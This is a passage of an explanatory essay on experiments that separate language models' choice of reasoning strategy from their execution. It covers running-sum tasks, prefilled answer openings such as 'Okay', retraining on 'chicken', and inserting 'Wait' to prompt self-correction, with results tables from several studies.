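Some evidence suggests that models stop working through every move when a puzzle gets large. In a blog post, Sean Goedecke reports that beyond eight or nine disks, models look for a shortcut instead, and that DeepSeek-R1 writes that the task is tedious even when told to go step by step. Shojaee and colleagues found that the models' reasoning got shorter once the puzzles passed the size at which the models failed. A model given the complete procedure can still choose not to follow it, so these experiments also need to check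 whether it did.

### Supplying the plan and the knowledge

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that gives the model both the plan and the knowledge it needs, so mistakes can only come from execution. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a list of five-letter words. The plan comes from the experimenter, who names one word per turn, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the totals should be 12 and then −18.

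A small error rate has large effects over many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects itself, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%, the feasible task length H is about 69 steps if the accuracy per step p is 99%, and about 693 steps if p is 99.9%. Raising p by 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long, but it would barely change the score on a test with one or two steps.

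Nearly all of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge. If having a skill means executing it reliably, these models had the skill for one addition but not for 15, so a claim that a model can execute a strategy should specify the number of steps.

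The error rate also grew as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues traced part of this to the models' own mistakes. They rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an addition as correct if it was right given the previous total. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free record but still did worse after a faulty one. In a hint experiment, a model that starts badly may therefore carry out the later steps worse than it could have after a correct start.

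Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue a pattern, or that omitting their earlier reasoning from the record may have protected them. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason, which supports the second explanation.

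In a last experiment, the models received many words at once and had to give the sum. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words at 80% accuracy. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These models were all available in 2025, yet GPT-5's figure is about eighteen times Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which is a reason not to treat any of these numbers as a limit on language models in general.

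The large effect of written reasoning also makes it harder to distinguish choosing a strategy from executing it. DeepSeek-V3 can add two numbers, and it can add many if it writes down each subtotal. When a model answers at once and gets the sum wrong, the diagnosis depends on how the strategy is described. If the strategy is "add up the list", the model failed at execution, but if it is "write down each subtotal", the model never tried it. If reinforcement learning makes a model write more subtotals, the gain would count as better execution under the first description and a better choice of strategy under the second. An experimenter therefore has to say how finely the strategy is described before attributing a failure, or a gain from training, to choice or execution.

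## Fixing the first words of the answer

Hints and instructions work only if the model follows them, but a prefilled opening doesn't depend on this because it is already part of the answer.

For a problem x, an opening c and the rest of the answer y, the chance that a model writes the whole answer is

P(c, y | x) = P(c | x) × P(y | x, c).

P(c | x) is the chance that the model begins with c, and P(y | x, c) is the chance that it continues with y after beginning that way. Prefilling sets the first factor to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, because the model's parameters stay the same. Accuracy in the free condition is a sum over openings, as it was over strategies. Openings are easier to work with than strategies because every answer has exactly one opening of a given length, and identifying it takes no judgment. But a given opening doesn't guarantee a particular strategy, so the experimenter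 still has to check which one followed.

The opening suggested earlier for the coin problem, "Before the third loss there were", suggests working backward and fits only that problem. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, from October 2026, tests openings of one or two tokens, such as "Okay", and uses the same opening for every problem. These openings cannot reveal part of a solution because they contain nothing about the problem.

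### Finding an opening without an answer key

The study mainly tests two base models, Qwen3-14B and Olmo-3-7B. Olmo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released the model's training data. The last sentence of Olmo's prompt had no period, so most of its answers began with one. On MATH-500, answers that followed this period with a blank line were right 71.6% of the time, while those that followed it with a single line break were right 24.8% of the time.

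These rates come from the free condition. On the 340 problems where Olmo used both kinds of opening, answers with the blank line were right 47 percentage points more often than the others, so the difference isn't only due to the blank line being more common on easy problems. This made it worth testing the effect of forcing the opening.

To choose one, the researchers took 30 practice problems and listed the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the model was most likely to write. They sampled 16 answers per problem after each opening and measured how much the final answers agreed, using the entropy

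H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of the 16 samples that gave answer a. H is 0 if all the samples agree and 1 if they split evenly between two answers. The researchers chose the opening with the lowest average entropy. For Olmo this was a period, a blank line and "Okay", which lowered the average from 1.46 to 0.44. For Qwen3-14B it was "Alright" and a comma.

Agreement is only a stand-in for accuracy, since a model that always makes the same mistake agrees with itself perfectly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the candidate with the lowest entropy was the end-of-text token, because missing answers count as agreeing with each other. The method worked well for Olmo. When the researchers tried 500 openings on MATH-500, the chosen one ranked eighth, 1.1 points behind the best. They had chosen it on other problems without using the correct answers, so its gain on MATH-500 does not come from picking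 whichever opening happened to score best there.

### Matching the trained model

The researchers then tested the base models and their RL-trained versions, with and without the fixed opening, on school word problems (GSM8K), mathematics competition problems (AMC 23) and programming problems (HumanEval). They sampled 32 answers per problem, each up to 31,744 tokens long.

| Model and test | Base, free | Base, fixed opening | RL-trained, free | RL-trained, fixed opening |
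|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AMC 23 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 69.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 34.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.0% |
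| Qwen3-14B, AMC 23 | 46.1% | 72.1% | 71.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, HumanEval | 86.3% | 82.6% | 88.7% | 83.4% |

On MATH-500, the opening has a recovery rate of 109% for Olmo and 99% for Qwen. The last column of the table shows the trained models' scores with the same forced opening as the base models, which helps show what training changed. In this condition, the trained Olmo model did slightly worse on MATH-500 than the base model, so any gain from training on that benchmark did not come from better text after "Okay".

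Olmo's results are different on the harder tests. With the opening fixed, the trained model was ahead by 11 points on AIME 2024, 10 on AMC 23, and about 6 on both AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. The AIME sets are small, but the trained model led on all four tests. Training therefore seems to have improved Olmo's continuations on hard problems, through better execution, better choices later in the answer, or both. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found that fixing the opening had a smaller effect on AIME problems, where forcing Qwen3-4B-Base to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from training.

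Qwen3-14B shows no such gap. However, the researchers trained the comparison version themselves, for only 300 steps and with answers of at most 4,096 tokens, and the results of a short training run are easier to match than those of a long one. The trained Olmo model is the one its developers released. Its low score on GSM8K is odd because the problems are easy, so the base model's lead on that test is weak evidence.

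The benefit also depends on the task. The researchers chose "Alright" on mathematics problems, and it lowered Qwen's score in programming.

With 16 tries per problem, Olmo solved 94.0% of MATH-500 in the free condition, and the opening raised this only to 95.4%. The opening mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. But on AIME 2024, Qwen's pass@16 rose from 37.9% to 61.5%. Qwen begins with "Alright" about 4% of the time, so 16 free samples have only about a 48% chance of including at least one such answer. A model that fails a problem 16 times in a row may still be well able to solve it after a rare opening.

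### What reinforcement learning changed

Reinforcement learning made the useful openings more common. In the researchers' own training runs, the chance that Olmo began with its chosen opening rose from 14% to 65%, and for Qwen3-14B it rose from 4% to 58%.

To see whether training had changed anything else, they gave the base and trained models the same text, taken from the trained model's answers, and compared their predictions for each next token. They measured the difference with the KL divergence,

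D = Σ p_RL(v) log [p_RL(v) / p_base(v)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and large when the trained model favors tokens that the base model considers unlikely. The divergence peaked at the first two positions and stayed low after that. This is an average over many answers, however. The models could still disagree sharply at a few scattered places in each answer, and such differences would hardly show.

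In a more direct test, one model wrote the opening of the answer and the other continued. The opening ended two tokens after the first blank line. When the trained Olmo model wrote the opening and the base model continued, accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 75.1% when the trained model wrote everything. When the base model wrote the opening and the trained model continued, accuracy was only 43.7%, close to the base model's own 41.7%. The second result is less informative because some of the base model's answers are a single line. In those cases, the opening may already have contained the final answer, leaving the trained model nothing to improve.

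The researchers also ran reinforcement learning with the opening already fixed. Before any training, fixing the opening made Olmo about as accurate as 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning did, and Qwen3-14B about as accurate as 50 steps did. Training with the opening fixed then added little. If training had mainly been improving the models' mathematics, it should have kept raising accuracy after the opening was fixed. The researchers trained on MATH problems and tested on MATH-500, so training might add more on harder problems.

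In another test, the researchers changed a single matrix of parameters in the base model's last layer, just enough to make the chosen opening 95% likely. They calculated the change from ten problems without using any answers. It brought accuracy close to the level reached by prefilling and barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. Such a small change, made without answers, can hardly have taught the model mathematics.

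The effect of training can also depend on the prompt. After training, a larger model, Olmo-3-32B, scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in training, but 54.3% with a different prompt that asked for the answer in a box. Starting its answers to the second prompt with a blank line and "Okay" raised the score to 92.4%. Someone who had tested the trained model only with the second prompt might have concluded that it lacked a skill, when the problem was only how it started its answers.

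### Longer answers and random openings

Answers that begin with "Okay" are longer. Olmo's average answer grew from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, so the opening might have helped only by giving the model more tokens to work with.

Several comparisons count against this. Some other openings led to answers about twice as long as those after "Okay", but accuracy was still lower than in the free condition. When the word after the blank line was "To" instead of "Okay", the median answer was half as long as in the free condition, but accuracy rose from 41.5% to 56.7%.

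The researchers also cut the answers off at various lengths and graded them again. Answers that began with "Okay" were ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens upward, and they reached the trained model's accuracy with roughly half the tokens. When Olmo chose its own opening, matching a single "Okay" answer required taking the most common answer among nine samples, which used 6.7 times as many tokens.

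In models that have already learned to reason at length, changing the first word can also shorten the reasoning a lot with little loss of accuracy. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers. They took the first 200 tokens of an answer, replaced only the first one, and let the model continue. On GSM8K, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" cut the rest of the reasoning in a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. The first word evidently keeps affecting the answer directly, even when the next 199 tokens are the same.

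Ten random openings served as placebos. Olmo scored between 27.0% and 42.3% on MATH-500 with five random pairs of tokens, and between 33.3% and 47.1% with five openings that each put one random token after a period and a blank line. All ten made the answers longer than in the free condition, but none came near the 76.9% that Olmo reached with "Okay" in the same comparison. None helped Olmo the way dummy Latin helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

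The parts of Olmo's opening also work separately. "Okay" without the blank line scored 74.9%, and the period and blank line without "Okay" scored 76.6%. The second works because Olmo continues with "Okay" 95% of the time after a blank line. "Okay" ranks 542nd among Olmo's possible first tokens, so a search limited to probable openings finds it only through the blank line.

An opening that describes careful work did worse than these nearly meaningless ones. The researchers used an automatic method, guided by correct answers, to write the best opening it could find. For Olmo, it produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully". With that opening, Olmo scored 67.0% on MATH-500, 11 points lower than with "Okay", and 9.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.0% in the free condition. The literal meaning of an opening is a poor guide to its effect, although the researchers ran the method only once per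 model, and it might do better on another run.

### The same word later in the answer

The researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of one of the first six paragraphs of Olmo's answers. This raised accuracy from 38% to between 69% and 71% when the word was in the first or second paragraph, but lowered it to between 23% and 30% when it was in the third to sixth. If "Okay" simply put the model into a more careful mode, it should have helped wherever it appeared.

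They also compared the model's internal activity after the inserted word with its activity on different kinds of training documents. Wherever "Okay" was inserted, the activity initially became more like the model's activity on long worked solutions. This resemblance lasted through the next 128 tokens after an early insertion but soon faded after a late one. By the third paragraph, the earlier text apparently determines the kind of answer too strongly for one word to change it.

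An experimenter who tried "Okay" only in the fourth paragraph would have found that it hurt performance and might have concluded that the model had no unused skill. A failed prefill is evidence that a model lacks a skill only if the experimenter has tried the prefill in more than one position.

### Teaching a model to reason after "Chicken"

To find out where the effect comes from, the researchers edited Olmo's training data. Olmo's developers train it first on a very large collection of text and then, in a stage called *mid-training*, on a smaller, selected one. The second collection includes nearly 150,000 long solutions written by other models, and 83% of them begin with "Okay".

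The researchers repeated a tenth of this mid-training three times, from the same starting point and with the documents in the same order. The first run used the original text. In the second, they replaced the word "okay" with "chicken" throughout. In the third, they made the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a set of short questions and answers. They then tested the models on MATH-500 with a 7,168-token limit.

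| Training text | Free | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| Same, and "Okay" used to label questions | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

In one example, the models had to factor an algebraic expression in an answer that began with "Chicken". The model trained on the original text made up a problem about chicken nuggets instead. The model trained on the edited text wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved it. It still treated a chicken as a bird in ordinary sentences.

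"Okay" worked as well as ever as an opening after the researchers removed it from mid-training, probably because Olmo had already learned something about it. It helped somewhat even before mid-training. But the chance that the model would write "Okay" after the blank line fell from 15% to about one in two million. The removal therefore changed only one of the two factors in the formula for openings, the chance that the model chooses the opening.

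In the third run, "Okay" stopped working because the model now followed it with an unrelated question and a short answer. The model had not lost its ability to solve the problems, since "Chicken" still gave 40.1%.

The edits also raised accuracy in the free condition, which is harder to explain. The edited models began more of their answers with an attempted solution, but the researchers do not claim that this caused the gain. Accuracy in the "Chicken" condition rose far more than in the free condition, so that result does not depend on what caused the free gain.

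The effect also appeared in other versions of the experiment. After a full mid-training run on ten times as much text, "Chicken" scored 76.9% and "Okay" 75.1%. Replacing "alright" with "duck" made "Duck" work as an opening, and similar edits worked for another model, SmolLM3-3B. An opening can work even if it is rare in the training solutions. Only 13 of them began with "Hmm", yet with the original text "Hmm" worked about as well as "Okay", presumably because the model had learned from other text that people use the two words in similar ways.

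An instruction in the prompt can acquire its effect in the same way. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training text, then began the prompt with either "Think step by step" or "Think duck duck goose". The model trained on the original text scored 12.2% with "Think step by step" and 6.4% with "Think duck duck goose". The model trained on the edited text scored 14.9% and 16.5%, respectively. Both scores rose, so some of the increase may be a general effect of the edit, but the nonsense phrase went from about 6 points behind to slightly ahead.

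Experiments that name a strategy in words are harder to interpret. When "Think step by step" helps a base model, the model may have understood the request and complied, or it may have learned only that the phrase tends to come before worked solutions, as a blank line and "Okay" do. Either way, the gain shows that the model can write such solutions. If an instruction fails, the model may lack only a learned connection between those words and the strategy, which is another reason to try several wordings.

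### A whole style in one word

These results suggest that an opening selects a kind of document the model learned to write during training. After "Okay", Olmo writes long solutions like those in its mid-training data. After "To", it writes more like a textbook, with phrases such as "First, we need to find". After "Answer", it usually writes a single line and stops. After "Problem", it restates the task and lists the steps of a solution, often without calculating the answer, and scores 6.3%.

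The words that models use when they reconsider a step also seem to come from training data. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that Olmo-3-7B wrote "wait" 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the first stage of training and 4.03 times after mid-training. They also examined 18 reinforcement learning runs on base models that rarely used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word remained rare in 17 of the runs.

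Olmo is a base model, but some of its training text consists of solutions written by models that had been through reinforcement learning. Part of what Olmo can do after "Okay" is probably copied from those solutions. The experiment therefore shows that Olmo had the skill before its own reinforcement learning, but not that a model trained only on ordinary web pages and books would have it.

No opening that the researchers tried worked on Llama-3.1-8B. "Okay" raised its MATH-500 score only from 0.5% to 2.0%. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 18.7%, and every opening they tested lowered that score. Llama may be bad at mathematics, or it may have the skill but not use it after a short opening, because it has seen few documents in which such an opening reliably comes before a careful solution. Prefilling cannot distinguish between these explanations.

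With the same four worked examples in the prompt, Olmo scored 38.8% in the free condition and 67.5% when its answer was made to begin with a blank line and "Okay". The examples were short, direct solutions, so they may have led the model toward that style. A test with examples alone would have missed much of what it could do.

An opening brings out a whole style, so it is a poor test of any single strategy. The researchers searched Olmo's answers for phrases typical of different behaviors. The percentages below are the shares of answers with at least one such phrase.

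| Opening | Accuracy | Planning | Checking | Backtracking | Trying another approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 41.5% | 65% | 49% | 48% | 27% |
| "Okay" | 76.9% | 100% | 97% | 99% | 55% |
| "To" | 56.7% | 76% | 5% | 0% | 1% |

Starting the answer with "Okay" made all four kinds of phrase more common. The gain might come from checking, backtracking, or some habit with no typical phrase, such as writing out every step of a calculation. The phrases are also only rough signs of what the model did, and a longer answer has more chances to contain any given phrase.

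The "To" answers were much more accurate than free answers but hardly ever contained a checking phrase, so checking cannot explain every gain. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the search selected "To determine", which raised its MATH-500 score from 54.9% to 71.5%. After reinforcement learning, that model scored 75.4% and still wrote almost nothing that looked like checking or backtracking.

A fixed opening can also rule out approaches that would have worked. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied why models fine-tuned to reason sometimes solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many tries. Encouraging more variety in the first tokens of the fine-tuned models' answers recovered some of the loss. Forcing the same opening on every problem may therefore underestimate what a model can do, because it tests only one style of answer.

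To learn whether checking causes the gain from "Okay", an experimenter would have to keep the opening and change only the checking, for instance by preventing the model from writing "wait" or by adding a check to an answer that lacks one.

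## Making the model check its work partway through

An experimenter can also use prefilling to prompt a check partway through an answer. The usual design starts from an answer with a known error. For the coin problem, the experimenter might write "Before the third loss there were 5 coins" (the correct number is 6), then add "Wait," and let the model continue. Suppose that without "Wait," the model continues from 5 and answers 26, but with it the model corrects the 5 and answers 30. The model could find and fix the error, but did not start looking for it on its own.

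The technique of adding "Wait" when a model tries to stop goes back to s1, a reasoning model that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues presented in January 2025. The s1 team added the word several times if necessary, and the longer reasoning improved the model's performance, according to Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. Because the team did this to right and wrong answers alike, the improvement reflects the number of wrong answers the model fixed minus the number of right answers it made wrong. Most later experiments start from wrong answers only.

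### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) is designed to separate models that cannot correct an error from models that can but do not. Each test item pairs a question with a wrong answer. In one condition, the wrong answer is part of the user's message and the model replies to it. In the other, the same words begin the model's own answer and the model continues from there. One model explained that 1 + 1 is 2 when a user's message gave the answer as 3, but when its own answer began with the same error, it stopped without correcting it.

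Tsui measures the difference with the formula

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) ÷ (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer on 80 of 100 items when the error is the user's and on 20 when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A model that scores 8 and 2 has the same blind spot, so a large blind spot does not mean that a model is good at correcting users' errors.

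The items come from three sets. The first has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as the sum above. The second has 1,313 school word problems, each with a correct solution into which GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake. The third has 448 solutions in which a language model had made a real mistake. Tsui tested 14 open models that follow instructions but do not reason at length before answering. Their blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, to about 7%.

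| Condition | Trivial questions | School word problems | Real mistakes by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's answer | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Same, with "Wait" added | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Same, with "But" added | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Same, with "However" added | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own answer without any added word, and Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%.

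The two main conditions also differ in whether the model starts a new answer or continues one. When it replies to a user, it can solve the problem from scratch without looking for the mistake. When the error is in its own answer, the text may already read as finished, so the model is most likely to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate this difference from the effect of whose error it is, and limits the claim to the effect of the role in the conversation.

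Inserting "Wait" makes the model continue, but it may also have other effects. Using a neutral word in the same place, such as "Next", would show how much of the gain comes from continuing alone. "But" and "However" are not neutral because both signal a change of direction.

Half of the trivial questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so a model that reacted to "Wait" by switching to the other number would be right every time without checking anything. Switching can't explain the result on the word problems, where the model had to produce the correct number, so the models evidently could do most of that arithmetic.

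On these tests, adding the word "Wait" closes almost the whole gap between ordinary models and reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 56.7% without it and 90.2% with it, which closed 98% of the gap with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 90.8%. But every answer in the tests contains an error, and the same word might close much less of the gap on ordinary problems, where many answers are right.

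### Training on 5,306 corrections

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five collections used to teach models to follow instructions, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

As a test, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two passes on 5,306 pieces of reasoning that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. On the word problems, its accuracy after an error in its own answer rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the training examples came from non-mathematical sources, so the model is very unlikely to have learned the arithmetic from them. But it may well have learned the habit of checking, and the same difficulty arises when researchers prime a model by fine-tuning.

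Part of the 76% also comes from the formula. After fine-tuning, the model did worse when the error was in the user's message, falling from 65.2% to 55.6% on the word problems and from 79.7% to 67.8% on the trivial questions. A lower score in that condition shrinks the blind spot even if the model corrects no more of its own errors than before.

In another experiment, Tsui left the text and parameters unchanged and shifted the model's internal activity at the last token of the error toward its state when the same error was in the user's message. Llama's accuracy on the word problems rose to 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size left it at 2.8%. This is good evidence that the model could correct many of these errors, because nothing in the text had changed to suggest a mistake. However, the shift may have worked mainly by making the model start over, since at this strength Llama sometimes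 wrote the marker that opens a new reply before it made the correction.

### Errors the model made itself

None of these items contain a mistake that the tested model made itself. Tsui therefore also collected answers in which models had made their own mistakes, and showed each answer to the same model as if a user had written it. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. For two models, these results can be compared with those for other errors.

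| Error, presented in the user's message | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in a school word problem | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| Real mistake by a language model | 18.1% | 57.6% |
| The model's own mistake in mathematics | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| The model's own factual mistake | 10.8% | 5.3% |

The problems differ in difficulty from row to row, which accounts for some of the decline. But when Tsui left out the olympiad-level problems, the models still corrected only 10.5% to 12.5% of their own mathematical mistakes.

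Tsui treats these figures as a lower limit on the share of errors that a model has the knowledge to catch. That is reasonable, but the figures don't show that seeing the error helped, because a model that retried the same problems without its earlier answer might get as many right. For the other 90% or so, the simplest explanation is that the model lacks the skill.

Planted errors are easier to correct partly because of where they fall. Suppose a model can solve 90% of a set of problems. If an experimenter plants an error in every solution, nine out of ten are in problems the model can solve, while the model's own errors are all in the remaining tenth. The errors that remain in a strong model's work tend to be ones it cannot fix. This fits Li's finding, summarized in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors than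 weaker ones do.

The same thing happens within a single solution. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on multiplication and 4-by-4 Sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The researchers then gave the models solutions that ended right after an error. Some of these errors were planted, and others came from another version of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions.

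On Sudoku, the Qwen2.5 model noticed 94% of the planted errors but 8% of its twin's. On multiplication, the Gemma 3 model noticed 83% of the planted errors and 20% of its twin's. Qwen2.5 noticed 78% of its twin's multiplication errors but fixed only 40%, compared with 99% of the planted ones. When it failed to fix an error, it wrote the same wrong result again a quarter of the time.

The planted errors were similar in kind to natural ones but occurred in different places. For the multiplication problems, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted errors for each step where a twin had gone wrong, and in at least 95% of cases these included the twin's exact mistake. An error planted at random usually replaces a step that the model would have calculated correctly, so recalculating that step exposes the error. A natural error occurs at a step that the model tends to get wrong, so recalculating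 it often gives the same result.

### Base models during pretraining

The models in these experiments had all been trained beyond text prediction. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by Essential AI, examines base models instead. It uses 40 versions of the OLMo-2 models (7, 13 and 32 billion parameters), saved at different points in pretraining, the first and longest stage of learning to predict text. The researchers prepared misleading solutions to six sets of questions on mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, for instance by leaving out a step or changing a number. They then added "Wait," and let the base model continue.

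In 231 of 240 combinations of a model version and a question set, the model recovered from at least one planted error. This standard is very easy to meet, since one set had 9,070 items and a single right answer could be luck. The trend across versions is more informative. Those with more training recovered more often, and the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of training compute averaged 0.76.

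When the errors were their own, the models recovered at least once in 154 of the 240 combinations. The questions were hard, since the researchers used only those that every saved version of a given size had answered wrongly. Versions with more training were more likely to write that something was wrong, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.88 on the six sets. Their accuracy rose less consistently, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.69. The models often used the strategy without it improving their answers.

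The researchers also varied the added words on school word problems. They compared "Wait," with adding nothing and with adding "Wait, I made a mistake". The accuracy after "Wait," closely followed the formula

accuracy = e × B + (1 − e) × A.

Here e is the share of answers in which the model explicitly points out an error after "Wait,". B is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and A is the accuracy when nothing is added and the model doesn't mention an error. If e is 40%, B is 50% and A is 10%, the accuracy after "Wait," is 26%. So "Wait," seems to help to the extent that it gets the model to write that there is a mistake. Once it does, it performs about as well as when the experimenter writes this for it.

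Kou and colleagues found that the finished OLMo-2-7B base model rarely uses the word spontaneously, at 0.16 occurrences per thousand tokens. With planted errors, the model seldom begins a correction but can often complete one, as expected if it has the skill but seldom uses it. It had also received no reinforcement learning that could have taught it to make corrections.

### What the word gives away

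"Wait" prompts the model to look at its work again, but it can also hint that the work is wrong. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) points out that people use the word to signal reflection and correction as well as a pause. In ordinary writing, a sentence that begins with "Wait," after a calculation usually objects to it, so a model that has learned this pattern can treat the word as evidence of an error. Deciding whether there is an error is part of checking, and the experimenter does some of this for the model by adding the word only to wrong answers.

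How strongly "Wait" suggests an error depends on the text the model was trained on. *Oops, Wait* (2026) finds that reasoning models write "wait" both before and after they reach an answer. Before an answer, the word tends to introduce a new idea or an objection, and afterward it tends to introduce a second look at the solution. For a model trained on text of this kind, "Wait" is weaker evidence of an error.

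A test made up entirely of wrong answers can't reveal this problem. A model that wrote "I made a mistake" after everything would look like an excellent checker. The missing control adds the same word to correct work and counts the damage. For a model that starts with accuracy a, fixes a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones,

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × d.

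Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. When the experimenter adds "Wait" after its answers, it corrects 30% of the wrong ones and changes 10% of the right ones to wrong. Its accuracy gains 6 points and loses 8, falling to 78%. If the experimenter had tested only the wrong answers, accuracy would have risen from 0% to 30%.

### Adding the word to correct work

Kou and colleagues ran a version of this control. They took partial solutions that were correct so far, added one of several words, and had different versions of Olmo-3-7B continue the solutions. They used a language model to judge whether each continuation revised the last correct step.

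| Added word | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Okay," | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% |

On these figures, "Wait," leads the model to revise correct work more often than a neutral word does, especially after reinforcement learning. But the judge was unreliable, finding only 27% of the revisions that people found in a sample they also labeled. Kou and colleagues also used a program to look for changed numbers, and it detected no difference between "Wait," and "Next,". However, another model confirmed only 5 of the 50 flagged changes it reviewed. Kou and colleagues consider the experiment inconclusive. It also does not measure damage, since a model can revise a correct step and still reach the right answer.

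*MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, provides clearer figures on damage, although it uses a separate review step instead of an added word. When five models without long reasoning reviewed their own answers, they improved 233 and made 342 worse, so accuracy fell by 2.1%. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had reported a mistake that was not there. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions (2.6%) and least on the hard ones (1.1%). The formula predicts this order if the models fix a similar share of wrong answers and spoil a similar share of right ones at each level, because easy questions leave more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

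Models left to themselves are still more likely to check when there is an error. Kou and colleagues also prepared pairs of partial solutions, one correct and one with a planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether Olmo-3-7B wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. The base model did so after 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. Training made the model more likely to check in both cases, but the increase was much larger after an error.

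That is a change in strategy selection. It may also be a change in execution, because a model that writes "wait" mainly after errors must have detected something wrong before writing it. When an experimenter adds "Wait" regardless of what comes before it, the word's placement no longer depends on whether there was an error, which is probably one reason why rules that insert it at fixed places can lower accuracy.

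## Letting a trained model make the choices while the base model writes

An experimenter who doesn't know where a "Wait" belongs can let the RL-trained model decide. The base model writes the answer, and the trained model replaces a word only where it would have written a different one. If the base model has the skills and lacks only the ability to choose when to use them, a few replacements should recover most of the accuracy that training added. A base model that lacks the skills should keep making mistakes in the text between replacements.

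In the coin problem, the base model might be about to write "Try 20 coins" where the trained model would write "Start from the last number". The experimenter inserts the trained model's first word, "Start", and lets the base model write the rest, so the base model still has to do the additions and doublings.

### One token in twenty-five

Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied the liar puzzles, ran this experiment in October 2026 with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it that they had trained by reinforcement learning. They tested both on the 120 problems of the AIME competitions from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers per problem and at most 8,192 tokens per answer. The two models read the same text and produce one answer together:

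1. Each model ranks the possible next tokens.
2. If their top-ranked tokens differ, the software writes the trained model's top token.
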